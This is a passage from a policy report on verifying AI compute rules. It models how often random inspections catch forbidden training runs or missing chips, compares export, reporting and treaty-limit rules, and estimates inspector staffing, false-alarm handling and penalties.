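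Under either standard, officials have to decide how large a violation must be to matter and how long they would need to respond. Size matters greatly for AI chips. A hundred missing H100s would need about 40 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, while 100,000 would need about two weeks. An inspectorate enforcing a limit on training can therefore ignore the loss of a hundred chips, but would have very little time to respond to the loss of 100,000.

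The right standard also depends on what the other side wants. If it gains nothing by violating a rule, the deterrence threshold is zero. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, for example, had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, explained that neither country had an interest in evading the treaty because both planned to make the reductions anyway.

### Catching a run before it ends

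Suppose inspectors visit a site at random, making r visits a day on average, and a visit during a forbidden run finds it with probability b. The chance that they find the run on any one day is about r × b, so the chance that it survives the day is 1 − rb. Over T days, the run survives with probability (1 − rb)<sup>T</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−rbT</sup> when rb is small. The chance of catching it while it is still going is therefore

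P = 1 − e<sup>−r × b × T</sup>

With one visit a year, r is 1/365. If b is 0.9 and the run lasts 90 days, r × b × T is 0.22 and P is 20 percent.

| Random visits a year | 14-day run | 30-day run | 90-day run | 180-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 20% | 36% |
| 4 | 13% | 26% | 59% | 83% |
| 12 | 34% | 59% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 52 | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only the product of the three quantities matters. Twelve visits that each find a run 90 percent of the time do as well as 24 visits that each find it 45 percent of the time. Avenhaus and Krieger similarly conclude that a few thorough inspections or many weaker ones can guarantee the same detection time at nuclear plants.

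That exchange fails if the same forged log passes every check, just as a good counterfeit serial number would.

A visit detection rate of 0.9 is also optimistic for rules about use. An operator can stop a job in seconds when inspectors reach the gate, so the inspectors depend on whatever evidence the job left behind. With hashes saved by the chips or recordings from network taps, 0.9 may be achievable. If inspectors have only the operator's own logs, and assuming b is then 0.2, twelve visits a year catch a 90-day run 45 percent of the time.

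Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspectors who want to find a violation as early as possible from those who must find it within a critical time. With twelve visits a year and b at 0.9, the average wait to detection is 34 days. This average is useful for missing chips, because the harm grows a little with each day they are gone. It is less useful for a limit on training, because a run discovered the day after it finishes has already produced the model.

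Even detection on the last day of the run is too late if governments need time to act. After inspectors collect evidence, analysts have to interpret it, political leaders have to judge whether it shows a violation, and somebody has to negotiate a remedy. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. That delay was tolerable because radars take years to build.

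If responding to a forbidden run took 21 days, inspectors would have to find a 90-day run within its first 69 days. Twelve visits a year would then have an 87 percent chance of success instead of 93 percent, and inspectors would need 16 visits a year to get back to 93 percent.

### Three rules compared

**Chips must stay where they were sold.** The Chip Security Act would be a rule of this kind, and it may soon become law. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defense bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version a House committee passed lets the Commerce Department choose among audits, location signals and other methods (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The law's detection rate therefore depends on which methods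 the department chooses, and it hasn't chosen yet.

The gains can be large. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). Assuming a 20 percent margin, a smuggler would gain $60 million from sales of that size. US export law allows a civil fine of twice the value of the goods, here $600 million, which would put the deterrence threshold at 9 percent. But a shell company might be able to pay only $30 million, which would raise the threshold to 67 percent.

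Prison is probably the penalty that matters most to smugglers. A consultant in the Super Micro case has already pleaded guilty (Holloway 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*). If we also assume that a smuggler considers the likely sentence as bad as losing another $210 million, the required detection rate falls to 20 percent.

One reason to aim higher than that is to deter more smugglers. Epoch AI roughly assumes that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all chip diversion. If that is right and smugglers know it, those who carry on must expect to lose less than three times what they stand to gain if they are caught. A detection rate of 50 percent would deter anyone who expects to lose more than they stand to gain. The rule can tolerate the remaining misses because the harm from smuggled chips builds up over the years they keep working, so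 a discovery six months late still prevents most of it.

**Companies must report large training runs.** The EU's AI Act has such a rule for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million. Suppose it could gain $50 million by releasing a model a little earlier without the paperwork. The threshold is 8 percent if the regulator imposes the full fine and 45 percent if it imposes a tenth of it. (The turnover and the gain are assumptions.)

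This rule also gives inspectors more time, because any harm from an unreported run comes when people start using the model. If a company trains for 90 days and tests for another 90, inspectors have 180 days to find the run, as long as the records survive. Two random visits a year would catch 59 percent of such runs. The release of a powerful model is evidence that somebody trained it, so visits matter most for models that companies keep for internal use.

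**Rival states must not train above a limit.** Nobody can measure the gain from breaking this rule, which might be a lead in weapons design or cyberattacks, and the penalty is just as uncertain. Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from breaking the agreement in return to sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes. If a state expects that being caught would mean losing the gain plus four times its value, the threshold is 20 percent. If it expects to lose only the gain, the threshold is 100 percent, and inspections can't deter it.

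The inspectorate therefore has to rely on catching the run in time. Ninety days is a convenient figure for the run's length, but a large campus could finish much sooner. A tolerable miss rate is perhaps 10 percent, which is also the rate Shavit chose and the IAEA accepts for its most sensitive material.

| | Chips stay where sold | Companies report large runs | States train below a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
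| Gain from violating | $60 million on a $300 million shipment | $50 million | No price |
| Penalty that seems realistic | $240 million, mostly the value placed on avoiding prison | $60–600 million | From nothing to several times the gain |
| Detection rate that deters | 20% | 8–45% | 20–100% |
| Time before serious harm | Months to years | About 180 days | 90 days or less |
| Tolerable miss rate | 50% a year | 50% before release | 10% during the run |

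The miss rates in the last row are judgments, and a government that feared a particular model more than most would choose lower ones.

### A scheme with 30 inspectors

The 300 declared sites in the earlier example include 30 large ones and 270 small ones. If an inspectorate makes twelve random visits a year to each large site and about seven a year to the small sites combined, it makes 367 visits a year. If each team of three completes 40 visits a year, allowing for travel, reports and leave, the inspectorate would need ten teams, or 30 inspectors, and could make 33 extra visits to follow up tips. That is about 13 visits per inspector, slightly more than the IAEA average of about 11. At the IAEA's cost of roughly $50,000 a visit, which includes laboratories and analysts, the 367 visits would cost about $18 million a year.

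The inspectors can draw the dates in advance, as long as they keep them secret. In a model of nuclear inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) found that the inspector does just as well by fixing the plan at the start as by adjusting it along the way. Setting the dates early also makes it easier to book flights and interpreters.

At the large sites, this scheme would catch 93 percent of 90-day runs before they ended. It would also catch practically all losses of more than about 1 percent of the chips within a year. Each small site would have only a 2.6 percent chance of a visit each year. That roughly meets the deterrence threshold given earlier for a small, lasting violation with a heavy penalty, but it offers almost no chance of interrupting a run.

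Ten small sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each could together perform 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The seven visits would have about a 6 percent chance of catching them in time. Baker and colleagues observe that a system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a sensible violator would exploit that part. A state that knew about this scheme would therefore link its small sites instead of using its large campuses.

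One random visit a year to every small site would raise the chance of catching this distributed run to 89 percent. This would bring the total to 630 visits, requiring 16 teams, or 48 inspectors. The table shows other changes. In every row except the second and third, the chance of catching a run at a large site stays at 93 percent.

| Change to the scheme | Visits a year to each large site | Total visits | Inspectors |
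|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 367 | 30 |
| Accept a 59% chance at large sites | 4 | 127 | 12 |
| Require a 99% chance at large sites | 21 | 637 | 48 |
| Runs last 30 days | 36 | 1,087 | 84 |
| Runs last 14 days | 77 | 2,317 | 174 |
| Visits find half as many violations | 24 | 734 | 57 |
| Twice as many sites of both sizes | 12 | 734 | 57 |
| One visit a year to every small site | 12 | 630 | 48 |

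Shorter runs reduce the chance of detection the most. The computing capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If a site keeps up that pace, a run that takes 90 days today will take 45 days in seven months and about 22 days in fourteen. The chance of catching it with twelve visits a year would fall from 93 percent to 74 and then to 49. Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent runs of a fixed size indefinitely, but that inspections can provide time to prepare for what the newest models can do. A limit that rose with the industry's capacity would keep runs above it long enough to catch, though it would also permit more powerful models each year.

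The other two rules need fewer people. Two teams, or six inspectors, could enforce the reporting rule by visiting each large site twice a year and making seven visits a year to the small ones. Six teams could make the about 231 visits needed to find missing chips within a year at half of all violating sites, large or small. Location signals or private auditors could replace most of those visits.

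### Inspectors who live next to the largest sites

A resident team of three inspectors, working all year from an office at one site's gate, costs about as much as a traveling team that can make 40 visits a year. Residents are therefore the better choice only when a site needs more than 40 checks a year. For a 93 percent chance of detection, a site needs that many if the run inspectors must catch is shorter than about 27 days.

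The largest campuses fit that description. Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five days. Twelve random visits a year would catch a five-day run there 14 percent of the time. A resident team that checked once on each of 250 working days would catch it 95 percent of the time, again with b at 0.9.

Stationing resident inspectors at the five largest sites would take 15 people. Eight traveling teams could cover the other 25 large sites and the seven visits to small ones, for a total of 39 inspectors instead of 30. The nine extra inspectors would give far better coverage of the five sites where the fastest runs could take place.

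Residents have other advantages. They learn what normal work looks like, they can see trucks arrive, and employees can approach them without attracting attention. But they also make friends, and an inspector who eats lunch with the site's engineers every day may accept an explanation that a stranger would question. The inspectorate could move residents every year and have traveling teams repeat some of their checks. It also needs to vary the method, because a forged record that satisfies the residents on Monday will probably satisfy them all week, making their 250 checks little more effective than a single check.

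New START's negotiators dropped the resident monitors at missile plants as too costly for what they added. Missile plants make a few large objects that other inspectors can count later, but a data center can complete a forbidden run between two visits.

### When the alarm is false

Some honest sites will fail a check. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish yes-or-no checks, such as whether a seal is broken, from measurements. In their models, both can miss a violation, but only measurements can produce a false alarm about an honest operator. Reading serial numbers is close to a yes-or-no check, though errors in the list can cause false alarms. Power readings and re-runs of logged jobs are measurements, so a limit on training, which is checked with them, will produce more false alarms than a rule about location.

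If 5 percent of visits to honest sites end in an alarm, the 367 visits would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If one large site tried a forbidden 90-day run that year, the inspectors would probably find it, but only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

A second check by a different method changes this quickly. We assume each further check clears 95 percent of honest sites and confirms 90 percent of real violations.

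| Stage | False alarms a year | Chance that the one real run is caught | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the visit | 18 | 93% | 5% |
| After a second check | 0.9 | 84% | 48% |
| After a third check | 0.05 | 75% | 94% |

Each added check wrongly clears some violators. The inspectorate can partly make up for this by making the first check more sensitive, because the later checks remove most of the extra false alarms. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* uses the same approach. Its first pass wrongly flags one satellite in 1,000, or at most about ten in all, and a second spacecraft then inspects the flagged satellites at closer range.

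The checks also have to be fast. Baker and colleagues set out steps for ambiguous findings, each more costly than the one before. The table adds assumed time limits to fit these steps within the 21 days allowed earlier in this report.

| Step | What prompts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator explains the mismatch | Any alarm | 2 days |
| A second team takes a larger sample and uses another method | An explanation that doesn't fit the evidence | 7 days |
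| Inspectors see more detailed results and question the operator's engineers | A second method that agrees with the first | 12 days |
| The operator switches off the chips in question | A serious risk that the run will finish first | Until the case is settled |
| Governments impose part of the penalty | Strong evidence that falls short of proof | After the investigation |

Switching off all the chips at Colossus 2 would cost about $71 million a day at $2 an hour per H100, the price that Baker and colleagues use. An inspectorate that shut down a site after every alarm would soon lose the right to do so. But the first three steps take too long for a five-day run, so an agreement that covers such fast sites would have to allow a pause within hours. The agreement could reduce the cost by limiting the pause to suspect chips and compensating operators that turn out to be honest.

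A partial penalty discourages an operator from committing many violations that are each too unclear to prove. Suppose inspectors can prove only a quarter of the violations they find, and the full penalty is 200. A violator they find then loses 50 on average. If each unproven case brought a penalty of 50, the average loss would rise to 87.5. Some honest operators would be penalized too, which is a good reason to impose the partial penalty only after an alarm has survived the third check.

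### When a finding brings no penalty

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms-control experts, says verification raises three questions: whether inspectors can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what happens next. Most technical work on AI inspections is about the first question.

Iklé (1960) took up the last one in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection deters nobody who expects the consequences to be smaller than the gain. In a later article, he separated responses that only restore the previous balance from those that punish. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recalls that a cheater sees the first kind as "heads you lose, tails we're even". For such responses, the loss L is zero, so the deterrence threshold is g/(g + 0), or 100 percent.

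Early detection helps even then. If inspectors stop a run on 100,000 H100s after 45 days, the violator has used about $216 million of computing and has no finished model. The violator bears this loss even without a sanction, which is one reason a fast inspectorate can deter states that a slow one can't.

According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts believed that the United States lacked the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet cheating, so better monitoring wouldn't have made the Cold War treaties worthwhile. In agreements with many members, some may also not care about a particular violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. A government that doesn't feel threatened by a rival's training run may prefer to keep selling chips to that rival.

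Governments can also avoid acting by disputing the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Asia but failed to convince many US allies. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by having inspectors from several countries take each sample and agreeing on the tests beforehand.

Punishing a violation also requires knowing who is responsible. When a forbidden run takes place on rented chips, the customer, the data center and the host government may all blame one another. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the data center and its government to report violations. If they report the run, suspicion falls on the customer, but if an inspector finds it first, the data center and its government share the blame.

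### The argument over near-certainty

One argument for accepting a modest detection rate is that most serious violations take more than one attempt. A state that wants to overtake its rivals would probably need several large runs, including some that fail. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching each run, they have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of three. Inspections can also be useful when they catch nothing. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argues that they reduce the worst-case estimates on which military planners base their spending. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called total certainty unobtainable in the preface to a 1985 book on verification. An agreement with ordinary inspections may therefore be better than waiting for a perfect one.

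Skeptics answer that officials tend to call a violation insignificant when they don't want to deal with it. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War paper *The Verification Issue* argued that American policy had wrongly assumed Soviet cheating would be deterred or wouldn't matter, citing a new long-range missile among its examples. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that a treaty covering small, mobile and easily hidden weapons would need a higher standard than New START, particularly if China joined. AI chips are smaller and easier to hide than any of those weapons.

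A completed model is also harder to undo than an extra missile. Its owner can copy it in minutes, and inspectors who arrive a week later can't reverse its training. Even a 93 percent detection rate looks weak against repeated attempts. If there were one attempt a year for ten years, the chance of stopping all ten would be 48 percent. A 99 percent detection rate would raise that chance to 90 percent.

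For rules about reporting and the location of chips, the case for modest rates seems stronger, because the harm accumulates slowly and a late discovery is still useful. For a limit on training by rival states, the skeptics are probably right to demand a higher rate, but employees and intelligence agencies can help reach it, as well as more visits. If visits catch 93 percent of forbidden runs, employees expose half of those that remain, and intelligence agencies find 30 percent of the rest, the combined rate is about 97.5 percent. This calculation is weak because it assumes that the three work independently, and a government that can forge a data center's records may also be able to frighten its staff into silence.
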